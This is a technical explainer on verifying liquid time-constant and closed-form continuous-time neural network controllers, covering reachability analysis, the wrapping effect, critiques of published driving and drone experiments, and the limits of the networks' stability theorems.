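# Safety Verification of Liquid Time-Constant and Closed-Form Continuous-Time Networks

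## Liquid networks, feedback control and what it means to verify a controller

Liquid time-constant networks (LTCs) are small neural networks whose neurons follow differential equations and respond at a speed that depends on the input. Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner, Alexander Amini, Daniela Rus and Radu Grosu, working at MIT, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and TU Wien, introduced them in 2018, modelling them on the nervous systems of small animals such as the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. A later variant, the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC), replaces the differential equation with a formula that approximates its solution. "Liquid network" covers both. Researchers have trained such networks to steer cars and fly drones, often using a sparse, worm-like wiring known as a neural circuit policy.

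Proponents describe liquid networks as compact, interpretable and open to verification. Verification here means a mathematical proof that a controller keeps a physical system out of danger, rather than a good record in test drives. Control theory defines the term fairly exactly.

### A neuron that follows a differential equation

Most neural networks compute an output from an input and keep no memory of earlier inputs. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and computes each new state from the previous one and the latest input. A controller needs this memory when one reading is not enough. For example, a single photograph of a road does not show how fast the car is moving. An ordinary recurrent network updates its hidden state in discrete steps and holds it constant between them.

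A differential equation is a rule for change. It gives the rate at which a quantity is changing right now, and the quantity's whole future follows from that rule plus a starting value. The simplest useful case is

dx/dt = −x/τ

where x is the quantity, dx/dt is its rate of change, and τ (tau) is a positive number, the time constant. The larger x is, the faster it falls. With τ = 10 seconds and a start at 1, x is about 0.37 after ten seconds and 0.14 after twenty. A large τ makes a sluggish neuron and a small τ a quick one. Computers follow such a rule approximately, in short steps, each time adding the rate multiplied by the length of the step.

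A continuous-time recurrent neural network (CT-RNN) adds a drive to this decay:

dx/dt = −x/τ + f(x, I)

Here I is the input and f is a function with weights learned in training. If τ is 1 and a computer solves the equation in steps of length 1, the old state cancels out and the new state is f(x, I), as in an ordinary recurrent network. The survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) notes that this link went largely unrecognised for decades. It also describes the result that gave CT-RNNs credibility, a 1993 proof by Funahashi and Nakamura that a large enough CT-RNN can approximate any smooth dynamical system over a finite time to any desired accuracy.

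The LTC changes the drive. Where the CT-RNN adds f, the LTC adds f multiplied by the gap between x and a constant A. Collecting the terms in x gives the equation that Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, put at the centre of their paper:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)]·x + f(x, I)·A

Here x is the neuron's state (inside f, the states of all the neurons that feed this one), t is time, I is the input, τ is the neuron's base time constant, and A is a learned constant. The function f is a small neural network, also learned. Hasani and colleagues prove their bounds for the case where the output of f lies between 0 and 1.

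So f appears twice. In the second term it pulls x towards A. In the first it adds to the decay rate 1/τ, which means that the neuron responds with an effective time constant of

τ / (1 + τ·f)

The form of the model comes from nerve cells. *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018) presents the first version in terms of voltages and conductances. A cell leaks charge through its membrane, and an active synapse opens a second path, through which current flows in proportion to the difference between the cell's voltage and a fixed level. Opening this path moves the voltage towards that level and makes the cell react faster, because charge now has two ways to flow.

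Some numbers make this concrete. Take one neuron with τ = 10 seconds and A = 1, and let f depend on a single input through the S-shaped curve f = 1/(1 + e^(2.2 − I)). With no input, f is about 0.1 and the effective time constant is 10/(1 + 1) = 5 seconds. With an input of 4.4, f is about 0.9 and the effective time constant is 10/(1 + 9) = 1 second. The stronger input makes the neuron five times quicker. A CT-RNN neuron with the same τ and the same f behaves quite differently:

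| Input I | f | CT-RNN: time constant | CT-RNN: settles at | LTC: effective time constant | LTC: settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 s | 1 | 5 s | 0.5 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 10 s | 5 | 1.7 s | 0.83 |
| 4.4 | 0.9 | 10 s | 9 | 1 s | 0.9 |

The CT-RNN neuron heads for a higher level at an unchanged pace. The LTC neuron changes pace, and its level creeps up towards A without passing it. (A trained neuron can also have a negative weight on an input, in which case a stronger input slows it down. Since f stays positive, though, the neuron is never slower than its base τ.)

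Razzaq and colleagues point out that the long short-term memory network, a standard recurrent design from the 1990s, already has something like a liquid time constant. Its "forget gate", a number between 0 and 1 computed from the input, works as an adjustable time constant. A gate value of 0.9 corresponds to ten time steps and 0.5 to two. The LTC adds an explicit equation in which the time constant appears directly, and verification tools take explicit equations as input.

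### The closed loop

A network becomes a controller when its output acts on a system, which engineers call the plant. The standard teaching example is a cart on a rail with a pole hinged to its top. Four numbers describe it: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle from vertical, and the rate at which that angle is changing. The controller reads these numbers and sets a force on the cart, which changes the numbers the controller reads next. The plant and controller together form a closed loop.

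The example is popular because the pole is unstable. *State-Based Confidence Bounds for Data-Driven Stochastic Reachability Using Hilbert Space Embeddings* uses a version with published equations, simplified for small tilts, and a neural network as the controller. In that 2020 benchmark, the network has to keep the cart within 0.7 of the centre, its velocity between -1 and 1, and the pole within 30 degrees of vertical. Under these equations, a small tilt doubles about every 0.14 seconds if no force acts on the cart.

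Whether the pole stays up depends on the whole loop, so it can't be determined from the network alone. A network that copies an expert's pushes almost perfectly can still drop the pole, because each small error changes the next reading, which changes the next push. A controller without memory adds no state variables to the cart-pole's four, but each liquid neuron has its own state that evolves alongside the plant. In *Lagrangian Reachtubes*, Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2020) analysed a cart-pole with an LTC controller, which had twelve state variables in total, and one with a simple linear controller, which had four.

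### What a safety property contains

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) treats verification as proof that a controller produces only behaviour that meets a specification, from every starting state in some set. A safety specification requires a set of starting states, an unsafe set that the system must never enter, and a time horizon. For the cart and pole, the starting set might be every state with the pole within 3 degrees of vertical and the cart nearly at rest near the centre. The unsafe set might be every state with the pole beyond 30 degrees or the cart more than 0.7 from the centre, and the horizon might be ten seconds. The property is then that no run from the starting set enters the unsafe set within ten seconds.

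A claim that a controller "is verified" has no definite meaning until someone specifies all three. These choices can also make the claim nearly trivial. Suppose that every starting state lies within 0.0001 of perfect balance and rest, and that the horizon is one second. In the benchmark's equations, a pole that starts this close to upright takes more than a second and a half to fall to 30 degrees, even with no force on the cart. The safety property is therefore true, and provable, for a controller that does nothing.

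### Why many simulations are not a proof

Simulating the closed loop from many starting states cannot prove that the pole never falls, because a starting set such as "within 3 degrees" contains infinitely many states. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) gives the impossibility of simulating them all as its reason for computing with sets. A grid of starting states leaves gaps between its points, however many runs it uses. With 100 values per variable, the four plant variables require 100 million runs, and twelve variables would require 10^24.

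Random sampling provides weaker assurance. If 0.3 percent of the starting states led to a fall, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that 1,000 random runs included no fall. A thousand runs without a fall are therefore decent evidence that failures are rarer than that, but they do not rule out a small pocket of bad starting states. Such pockets are a particular concern with a learned controller, because nobody designed its behaviour in unusual states. Falsification, a deliberate search for a failing run, has the same limit. One failing run shows that the property is false, but, as Manganaris and colleagues stress, a search that finds none does not guarantee that the property holds.

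### Reachable sets, reachtubes and soundness

Verification tools work with sets of states instead of single runs. The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states that the system can be in at that time, from any allowed starting state. *Tight Continuous-Time Reachtubes for Lagrangian Reachability* (Cyranka, Islam and colleagues, 2018) defines a reachtube as a sequence of time-stamped sets running up to the horizon, where each set contains every state that the system can reach between one time stamp and the next. Each set must cover the whole interval because a pole could swing past its limit and back between two time stamps. If no set in the tube overlaps the unsafe set, then no run can enter the unsafe set before the horizon, which proves the property.

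Exact reachable sets usually cannot be computed. *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) notes that the problem is undecidable for many systems, particularly nonlinear ones, which means no algorithm can solve it in every case. Tools instead compute enclosures, which are sets somewhat larger than the true ones. A method is sound (many papers say "conservative") if its enclosures are proven to contain every reachable state. The proof must cover every source of error, including rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

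*RAZeR* (2026) gives a simplified version of a typical loop. At each time step, the algorithm chooses a point, approximates the dynamics near it with a linear map, applies the map to the whole current set, bounds the approximation error, and enlarges the resulting set by that bound. The next step starts from the enlarged set, so any excess carries over.

### The wrapping effect

Even when the dynamics are known exactly and there is no rounding, this repetition can make an enclosure too large to be useful. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) works through the classic example, Ramon Moore's rotating square, in detail. The system dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x moves every point in a circle around the origin. The starting set is a square of side 0.1 centred on (1, 0). The square turns as it travels round the circle, but its size never changes.

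Now suppose the tool can store only upright boxes, whose sides are parallel to the axes. After an eighth of a revolution the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it has side 0.1 × (cos 45° + sin 45°), or about 0.141. The tool stores this whole box, including four corners that no real run reaches. The next 45-degree turn tilts the box, and the smallest upright box around it has side 0.2. Each turn multiplies the side by √2. After eight turns the real square is back where it began, with side 0.1, but the enclosure has side 1.6.

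Shorter steps make the enclosure grow more. A turn through an angle θ multiplies its side by cos θ + sin θ, so over one revolution, eight turns of 45 degrees multiply the side by 16, and sixteen turns of 22.5 degrees multiply it by about 72. As the steps shrink, the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535. This growth from repeatedly enclosing a set in a simple shape is called the wrapping effect. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) describes how the computed set can grow exponentially with the number of steps while the true set stays small.

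Suppose the unsafe set in the example is every state with x above 1.5. The system is safe, because the real square never gets more than about 1.05 from the origin. But after one revolution the enclosure stretches from x = 0.2 to x = 1.8 and overlaps the unsafe set. Gruenbacher and colleagues call such false alarms "spurious intersections of the reachtube with the unsafe set". A sound enclosure proves safety if it misses the unsafe set, but an overlap is inconclusive because it may contain only states the system never reaches. Showing that the system is unsafe requires an actual failing run or an inner approximation, which is a set that contains only states the system can reach.

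The effect also influences the time horizons in published results. Once an enclosure starts to swell, it tends to blow up within a few more steps, and the tool has to stop. The reported horizon is often just the time at which this happened, and may be unrelated to how long the cart, car or drone has to stay safe.

The simplest remedy is to store a shape that turns with the set. Zhang and Yap covered the rotating square with small boxes to a tolerance of 0.02. When they tracked the square's orientation with Rudolf Lohner's method, they needed 85 boxes at every eighth of the revolution. With plain re-boxing, the count kept rising. Tracking orientation does not help with curvature. Their second example is a rule that bends a straight segment into a parabola. Any single convex shape that contains the parabola, such as a box or an ellipse, also contains a large empty region inside the bend, so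 only a collection of small pieces can follow the curve. They needed 213 boxes at a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 at 0.02. This example has only two dimensions, and the number of state variables is an exponent in their bound on the work.

A neural network in the loop adds its own wrapping problem. Manganaris and colleagues describe early methods that put a box around the network's possible outputs, passed the box to a tool for analyzing the plant, and repeated this at each step, with errors that compounded quickly. The box drops the information about which output goes with which state. For the cart and pole, the tube must then include spurious cases where the pole leans left but the cart receives the push meant for a pole leaning right, and in some of these cases the pole falls.

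### Statistical guarantees

Some tools give up soundness to scale better. *TubeDAgger* (2025) describes one of them, GoTube, which builds its tube from simulated runs. GoTube uses these runs to estimate how much nearby runs can spread apart, so that each run can represent a patch of starting states around it. It adds runs until the patches cover enough of the starting set's surface to reach a confidence level the user has chosen. The resulting tube is guaranteed only statistically, to be correct with a stated probability such as 99 percent.

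This guarantee is stronger than a set of simulations without failures because it extends to the states between the samples, but it falls short of soundness because there is still some chance that the tube misses a reachable state. *TubeDAgger* calls the approach "probabilistically sound", which readers can easily mistake for sound. The confidence percentage refers to the random sampling, so a tube at 99 percent confidence does not mean that the pole has a 99 percent chance of staying upright.

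## What the driving and drone experiments tested

People often conflate four claims about liquid controllers: that they are compact, interpretable by humans, robust in tests, and formally verified. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. The networks' developers have often made the first three claims, and in strong terms.

In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018) claimed "interpretable dynamics at the cell level" for small networks that controlled simulated systems and parked a real rover. In the best-known driving paper, *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) claimed "superior generalizability, interpretability and robustness" over black-box systems that were orders of magnitude larger. In IST Austria's press release, *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), Lechner said that the systems "only use 75,000 trainable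 parameters", and Hasani said that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". For drones, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* that the robustness they observed was "exclusive to liquid networks".

The team used "auditable" in a looser sense than "verified". Hasani's (2020) thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, which contains an earlier text of the driving study, uses "interpretability" and "auditability" interchangeably and notes that interpretability has no formal definition. He treats one model as more interpretable than another if people find its internal dynamics, decisions and outputs easier to understand. His publication list includes a reachability analysis from 2016, but it was of a reflex circuit in the worm. Neither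 the driving chapter of the thesis nor the drone paper by Chahine and colleagues contains a theorem that the car stays on the road or that the drone stays clear of obstacles.

### How a neural circuit policy is wired

The term "neural circuit policy" (NCP) has changed its meaning. In 2018 it referred to a real worm circuit put to new use. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018) describes keeping the wiring of the worm's tap-withdrawal circuit, which has nine classes of neuron, and learning only the parameters.

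The controllers that drove cars use a looser version. They keep the worm's four layers (sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons), but a program chooses the connections at random. In Hasani's procedure, each neuron gets a fixed number of connections (synapses) to randomly chosen neurons in the next layer, and each synapse is randomly set to excite or inhibit. Any neuron left without an incoming synapse receives the average number. The command neurons also get random synapses among themselves, which create the network's feedback loops. Training then adjusts the parameters but not the wiring.

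The driving network has 32 sensory neurons, 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron. The usual count of 19 neurons excludes the sensory neurons because they are just the 32 outputs of the encoder, the convolutional network that processes the camera image. The network has 253 synapses, each with four learned parameters: a strength, the slope and threshold of its S-shaped response curve, and the level towards which it pulls the receiving neuron. These account for 1,012 of the controller's 1,065 parameters.

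The 19-neuron LTC network has few parameters because its wiring is sparse, even though each LTC neuron needs more parameters than a plain CT-RNN neuron. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024), a later lane-keeping comparison, used a version with more inputs, which had 444 synapses and 1,833 parameters. The same 19 LTC neurons needed 6,365 parameters when fully connected, while plain CT-RNN neurons in the sparse wiring needed 482.

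### The car

The driving system had three parts. An encoder of five convolutional layers turned each colour image, 200 by 78 pixels, into 32 numbers. The 19 neurons turned those into a desired curvature for the car's path, and a simple geometric formula converted the curvature into a steering-wheel angle. The team trained the encoder and the liquid network together to copy a human driver. Hasani gives the sizes of this system and of the alternatives that the team put in the same car, a 2015 Toyota Prius:

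| Controller | Encoder parameters | Recurrent parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCP, 19 neurons | 79,420 | 1,065 | 80,485 |
| CT-RNN, 64 neurons | 79,420 | 6,273 | 85,693 |
| LSTM, 64 neurons | 79,420 | 24,897 | 104,317 |
| Convolutional network only | – | – | 5,068,900 |

Almost 99 percent of the NCP system's parameters are in the encoder. The whole system is 63 times smaller than the purely convolutional one, so it is fair to call it compact, but it is less than 25 percent smaller than the long short-term memory (LSTM) system. The larger ratios reported in the press compare only the recurrent parts, and some of them look wrong. Yuan (2020) reported in the trade outlet Synced that the control network was 970 times sparser than the LSTM and 241 times sparser than the CT-RNN, but the synapse counts in Hasani's table give ratios of about 97 and 24.

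The team first tested the networks offline, on about five hours of recorded driving around Boston. Each network predicted the human driver's path curvature and was trained and tested ten times, with a different tenth of the data held out each time. The NCP's mean squared error was 3.22 and the LSTM's was 3.17, a negligible difference given that the spread across the ten rounds was nearly 4 for both. The wiring seemed to matter more, since a randomly wired NCP and a fully connected one both had errors of about 5.2, though again with a spread of 4 to 5.

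None of the networks trained on public roads drove well on the private track used for live tests, where the roads were narrower and had no lane markings. The team therefore recorded 94 minutes of human driving on that track and trained new networks on the recordings. This matters for the claim of generalizability because the car drove itself on roads that were in its training data.

In the live tests, the car started from a set spot and accelerated to 4.47 metres per second (about 16 km/h). The network then steered it for one counterclockwise lap. Whenever the car left the road, a human steered it back and the team recorded a crash. Each network drove five laps with clean images, then two laps at each of three noise levels, although the caption of the crash chart implies three laps per level. The noise was random and independent for each pixel, with variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a brightness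 scale of 0 to 1. The noise was severe, since the typical error in a pixel at the highest level was 0.55, more than half the brightness range.

Hasani concludes from a bar chart of crashes that the NCP was significantly more resilient to rising noise than the other three networks. He also illustrates two places where the LSTM and the convolutional network left the road at the highest noise level. The NCP and the CT-RNN, which has no liquid time constants, stayed on the road both times. Some of the benefit may therefore come from continuous-time memory of any kind.

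Offline accuracy was a poor guide to how well the networks coped with noise. The LSTM had a much lower error than the NCP on the track validation data (3.70 versus 5.09), yet it handled noise worse. Hasani attributes this to training on recordings, which leaves out the closed loop between the network's steering and its later camera images.

This experiment comes closest to testing a safety property as defined in the previous section, because it has an unsafe set (off the road) and a horizon (one lap). But the starting set was a single spot, approached at one speed in one direction, and the evidence is about eleven laps per network. The experiment also tested only camera noise, which changes every pixel slightly and at random. Glare or a fallen branch changes a few regions a lot, and a network can cope with one kind of change and fail on the other.

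### Causal models and simulated drones

The group moved to simulated drones in *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* (Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues, 2021). They trained networks by imitation to fly towards targets and chase moving objects through photorealistic scenes, using only camera images. They report that their networks navigated robustly in tasks where advanced recurrent models failed. They also make the theoretical claim that LTCs "satisfy the properties of a causal model".

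That claim rests on a proof about dynamic causal models. In neuroscience, a dynamic causal model is a differential equation with separate terms for how the parts of a system drive one another, how an outside input changes that coupling, and how the input drives the state directly. As Chahine and colleagues summarise the theorem, an LTC reduces to a dynamic causal model if its function f is increasing, bounded and Lipschitz continuous. Lipschitz continuity means that the function's output cannot change faster than some fixed multiple of the change in its input. Vorbach and colleagues add that the equation has a unique solution and can capture interventions.

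The theorem's conditions concern the shape of f, and a badly trained network can meet them as easily as a good one. If every training image with a left turn also has a shadow on the left, an LTC may learn to steer by the shadow, and the theorem will still hold for it. The theorem establishes that the equation has a form suited to representing causes, while the drone flights provide empirical evidence about whether a given network has learned the right ones. Neither the theorem nor the flights prove that the drone will avoid any particular region.

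Tylkin, Wang and colleagues (2022) extended the case for interpretability to flight in *Interpretable Autonomous Flight Via Compact Visualizable Neural Circuit Policies*. They trained NCPs to reach goals and dodge moving obstacles, and argue that people can interpret the learned policy at the level of the neuron because it has few neurons. This argument concerns human understanding and doesn't provide a mathematical guarantee.

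### Flying to a red chair

Chahine and colleagues ran the largest set of real flights. A pilot flew a DJI M300, a commercial quadrotor, towards targets in a wood, and the team trained six kinds of network to imitate the flights. All six used the same encoder design, which turned an image of 256 by 144 pixels into 128 numbers, and sent velocity commands to the drone's flight controller. The liquid networks were an NCP built from LTC neurons and a CfC with the same style of sparse wiring. The others were an LSTM, two hybrids of a recurrent network and a learned differential equation (GRU-ODE and ODE-RNN), and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies convolutions along the time axis.

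For each test the drone started about ten metres from a red camping chair, with the chair in view. A flight succeeded if the drone settled within two metres of the chair and kept it centred for ten seconds. It failed if the chair left the camera's view for good, or if the drone had not arrived within 30 seconds. Every network flew 40 times in each of four places: the training wood, another part of the wood, a campus lawn and a brick patio with other chairs around as distractions. The numbers of successful flights, out of 40, were:

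| Network | Training wood | Other wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 34 | 38 | 36 | 27 |
| NCP (LTC neurons) | 40 | 38 | 23 | 21 |
| LSTM | 33 | 37 | 25 | 11 |
| ODE-RNN | 25 | 33 | 7 | 10 |
| GRU-ODE | 20 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| TCN | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the patio, the CfC reached the chair in 27 of 40 flights and the LSTM in 11, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But "exclusive to liquid networks" overstates the results, because the LSTM beat the NCP on the lawn, by 25 successful flights to 23, and came close to the CfC in the two woods.

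The team also tried harder versions of the task. From 20 metres, twice the training distance, the CfC reached the chair in nine flights out of ten and the NCP in five, while the LSTM never did. From 30 metres, the CfC succeeded in two flights out of ten and the NCP in one. In a "hike" past three chairs in a row, the CfC completed 14 of 20 runs (70 percent) and the LSTM 30 percent. When someone kept moving the chair, the CfC followed it for 8.8 checkpoints on average and the LSTM for 5.8. The researchers also altered the noise, brightness, contrast and colour saturation of recorded images and measured how far the resulting commands would have taken the drone from its original path. The CfC's commands would have caused the smallest deviation under all four changes.

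These results are limited evidence of safety. First, the team tuned each design and flew only the version with the lowest error, so the 40 flights of each design tested a single set of weights, and a second training run could have done better or worse. Second, the NCP's 40 successes out of 40 in the training wood are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 7 percent under the same conditions, and it then failed 19 times out of 40 on the patio. Third, reaching a chair is different from avoiding a collision, and the team chose a large chair partly so that the drone would never have to come dangerously close to it. A safety proof would also need a model of the drone's flight controller, which Chahine and colleagues describe as a black box that users can't modify.

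### Later flights

Robohub quoted a commentator who called the performance remarkable and said it was promising for reliable robots if other experiments confirmed it. Two later studies are relevant to whether the result can be confirmed.

*Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (Quach, Chahine and colleagues, 2024) is from the same group. The researchers trained CfCs with 34 liquid neurons on images rendered from a 3D reconstruction of real scenes, then transferred them to the same model of drone. They compared the CfCs with an LSTM about 25 times larger. They fed each CfC every image along with the time elapsed since the previous one, and varied the frame rate of the training data to see how much that mattered.

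In *LNN-Fly*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a group in Shenzhen, tested the same idea more directly. They used a laser scanner in place of a camera and a modified CfC core with 32 units. They trained the network in a simplified simulator at about 30 control updates per second, then tested it in a more realistic one, including at lower rates, with 20 trials per setting. At 30 updates per second with fresh sensor data, every network they tried, including the LSTM, succeeded in all 20 trials. At five updates per second, their network succeeded 12 times, a standard CfC succeeded 10 times, and the LSTM failed outright. When the researchers made their own network always assume the usual interval between updates, its successes fell from 12 to 5, so knowing how much time has passed accounts for much of the advantage. This supports the case for continuous-time networks, but it doesn't show that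 they are robust in general.

The network flew a real drone through an indoor corridor 20 times at two metres per second without a collision. No other network was flown for comparison, and 20 collision-free flights are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14 percent. Huang and colleagues say that success drops substantially when obstacles move fast.

Huang and colleagues also describe the network's update as having a "contraction form", which a reader could mistake for a guarantee. In control theory, nearby runs of a contracting system provably draw together. Here each unit moves towards a target value at a rate that depends on the input, which would be contraction if the target were fixed. But the target depends on the network's state, and the derivation ignores that dependence over short intervals. They present the structure as a bias that helps learning, and they prove no bound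 on the drone's state.

### What the interpretability evidence consists of

Most of the evidence for interpretability is of two kinds, pictures of what the encoder responds to and plots of what the neurons do.

The driving and drone studies both used a method called VisualBackProp to make saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's decision. The method scales the activity of the encoder's last layer up to the size of the layer before, multiplies the two, and repeats this back to the first layer. In the driving study, the NCP's maps highlighted the road's horizon, while the LSTM's mostly highlighted the roadside. Over 200 frames, the NCP's maps also changed least when noise was added. In the drone study, the liquid networks' maps highlighted the chair from the start of the flight.

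The encoder alone computes these maps. The 19 neurons influence them only through training, so a map can't show how the liquid network will use what the encoder has found. In some of Chahine and colleagues' flights, the LSTM's map correctly highlighted the chair, but the drone still flew off or headed for a different object, so a good map doesn't guarantee a good flight. They suggest, plausibly, that the encoder and the recurrent network had learned mismatched representations, and report that the liquid networks showed better alignment.

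For each neuron in the liquid network, Hasani coloured a map of the test track by how active the neuron was and how quickly it was responding as the car went round. One interneuron became active in left turns, and another in right turns. One command neuron was active on straight stretches and switched off in left turns. With 19 neurons, a person can look at every plot, which would be impractical with thousands, and Hasani writes that this "opens the neural networks' black-box nature". He also found that a single underlying pattern accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the NCP's neurons during driving, against 83 percent for the convolutional network, 60 percent for the CT-RNN and 51 percent for the LSTM.

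All of this describes recorded laps. "Active in left turns" is a correlation between a neuron and the road on one track, in laps that all ran counterclockwise. The network's input is 46,800 numbers per image, and the label was established only on the images recorded in those laps. The plot does not rule out that some other image, such as a straight road with an odd patch of sunlight, would switch on the same interneuron and make the car start to turn left.

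Hasani reports the "maximum Lipschitz constant" of every neuron and finds the NCP's activity much smoother than that of the other networks. A Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how fast a function can change anywhere, but Hasani computed the largest change in each neuron between consecutive time steps of recorded driving. That is a lower bound on the true constant, because an unrecorded situation might produce a bigger change. It also measures change over time, while verification requires a bound on how much the output can change when the input does.

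More recent work on interpreting robot controllers summarises a neuron's behaviour as a short logic program about the state of the world. For example, a rule might state that a neuron's activation is high if the car is left of centre and the road bends right. Rules are easier to check than plots, and researchers can use them to score how cleanly a network divides its task among its neurons. But like a label, a rule fitted to recorded behaviour does not prove that the controller is safe. A rule that matches the neuron on 99 percent of the recorded frames is a good description, but the car can still leave the road in the remaining one percent or on a frame that nobody recorded.

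Interpretability evidence can still help testers, because a neuron that fires for the wrong reason is a clue to where a controller might fail. To turn a description of a neuron's behavior into a guarantee, someone has to restate it as an inequality, such as "this neuron's output stays below 0.2 for every input in this set", and prove it. The LTC equation gives some inequalities that hold for any input, but they only bound the neuron's own state and the speed of its response.

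## Bounds that follow from the liquid time-constant equation itself

The bounds that hold for any input follow from the form of the LTC equation, so proving them does not require a reachability tool. Hasani and colleagues proved two, one on the effective time constant and one on the state, in the AAAI 2021 version of their LTC paper. Both require an assumption about f that does not always hold in the rest of the paper.

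### The two theorems

The proofs assume that f comes from S-shaped curves, each with values between 0 and 1, multiplied by positive weights. Let W be the largest value f can reach. The effective time constant τ/(1 + τ·f) equals τ when f is 0 and shrinks as f grows, so

τ/(1 + τ·W) ≤ effective time constant ≤ τ

For a neuron with τ = 10 seconds and f below 1, the effective time constant lies between 0.91 and 10 seconds whatever the input.

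The state bound is

min(0, A_min) ≤ x(t) ≤ max(0, A_max)

where A_min and A_max are the lowest and highest levels towards which the neuron's connections pull it. With a single level A = 1, the state stays between 0 and 1.

The proof is short if the equation is written as

dx/dt = −x/τ + f·(A − x)

The leak pulls x towards 0, and the synapse pulls it towards A with strength f. When x is above both 0 and A, −x/τ is negative and f·(A − x) is negative or zero, so x falls. When x is below both, the same two terms push it up. A state that starts between 0 and A therefore stays there. This argument does not depend on the number of neurons, the size of the weights or the input, and it holds for all the neurons in a network at once.

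Hasani and colleagues argue slightly differently in their supplement. They work out the sign of dx/dt exactly at the limit and then replace the derivative with a small finite step. Their proofs contain two misprints, a missing τ in the lower limit on the time constant and a reversed inequality in the lower limit on the state, but neither affects the results. They also don't state that the neuron must start inside the limits. For example, a neuron with A = 1 that starts at 5 is outside them until it has decayed.

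In the 2018 version of the model, the leak pulls the state towards a learned resting level V_leak rather than 0. Hasani and colleagues proved the same bound for that version, with V_leak in place of 0.

A computer's steps can break a bound that the equation respects. Take τ = 10, A = 1, f = 0.9 and x = 0. Simply adding the rate multiplied by the step length moves x to 1.8 in a step of two seconds, well above the limit of 1. The solver that Hasani and colleagues designed for LTCs computes

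new x = (x + Δt·f·A) / (1 + Δt·(1/τ + f))

where Δt is the step length. This gives 0.6. The formula is a weighted average of the old state, A and 0, with weights 1, Δt·f and Δt/τ. If f is not negative, a weighted average can't leave the range of the numbers it averages, so the state bound survives in the program at any step length, apart from rounding.

### When f is negative

Everything above fails if f can be negative. With τ = 1 and f = −1.5, the coefficient of x in the LTC equation is −(1 − 1.5) = +0.5, so the term that should make the state decay makes it grow. If A is 1 and the neuron starts at 0, its state is 3·(1 − e^(t/2)), which reaches about −19 after four seconds and −442 after ten, far outside the theorem's bounds of 0 and 1. The time constant τ/(1 + τ·f) is −2, so it no longer describes a response time.

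Runaway growth requires f below −1/τ, but the bounds on the state and the time constant can fail at less negative values of f. With τ = 1 and f = −0.5, for example, the neuron is stable but settles at −1, outside the range from 0 to 1, and its time constant is 2, above the supposed maximum of 1.

This matters because both versions of the paper say that f may have "an arbitrary activation function" and give tanh, which runs from −1 to 1, as the example. Hasani and colleagues also compare activations in an experiment on expressivity, meaning how complicated a pattern a network can produce. They pass a circular input through randomly initialised networks of 100 neurons and report a "computational depth", which grows with the number of steps the equation solver takes. The theorems do not cover all of these networks:

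| Activation | Values of f | Time-constant bound | State bound | Computational depth of the LTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0 to 1 | holds | holds | 7.0 |
| ReLU | 0 upwards | only the upper limit holds | holds | 56.9 |
| tanh | −1 to 1 | fails | fails | 9.2 |
| Hard-tanh | −1 to 1 | fails | fails | 81.0 |

The largest figure is for an activation function for which neither theorem holds. With the sigmoid, which the proofs cover, the LTC scored 7.0 and a CT-RNN scored 5.3, with spreads of about 5 and 4 across 100 tries. The evidence for a large gain in expressivity therefore comes mostly from networks that the stability proofs don't fully cover, although the paper's abstract presents stability and superior expressivity as properties of the same model.

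The software makes it easier to keep f positive, as the theorems require. *Source code for ncps.torch.ltc_cell* (Lechner and Hasani, 2022) multiplies a sigmoid by a weight and takes the weighted average described above in six sub-steps per input. Inhibition comes from a synapse whose level is low or negative, so f can stay positive as long as the weights do. *Source code for ncps.torch.ltc* (Lechner and Hasani, 2022), the layer that most users would call, starts every neuron at zero and by default passes the weights and leaks through a function with only positive outputs. The lower-level cell has that function switched off by default. It has a separate method that clips negative weights to zero, which the user's training code has to call. Someone who uses the cell directly and forgets this call can train a network with negative f, to which the theorems do not apply.

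The car-driving and pole-balancing controllers from earlier sections also have S-shaped synapses, so the bounds apply to them if their weights and leaks stayed positive during training.

### Why f appearing twice costs precision

Reachability tools often use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and computes the range of the result. This method is sound, but it treats each appearance of a variable as if it could take a different value, and the usual form of the LTC equation contains f twice.

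Suppose that τ = 1 and A = 1, and that f is known only to lie between 0.5 and 1. For a fixed f, the neuron settles at

f·A / (1/τ + f) = f/(1 + f)

The quotient f/(1 + f) increases with f, so its true range is 0.333 to 0.5. Interval arithmetic divides the numerator's range, 0.5 to 1, by the denominator's, 1.5 to 2, and gives 0.5/2 = 0.25 to 1/1.5 = 0.667. This range is 2.5 times as wide as the true one because each endpoint uses f = 0.5 in one place and f = 1 in the other.

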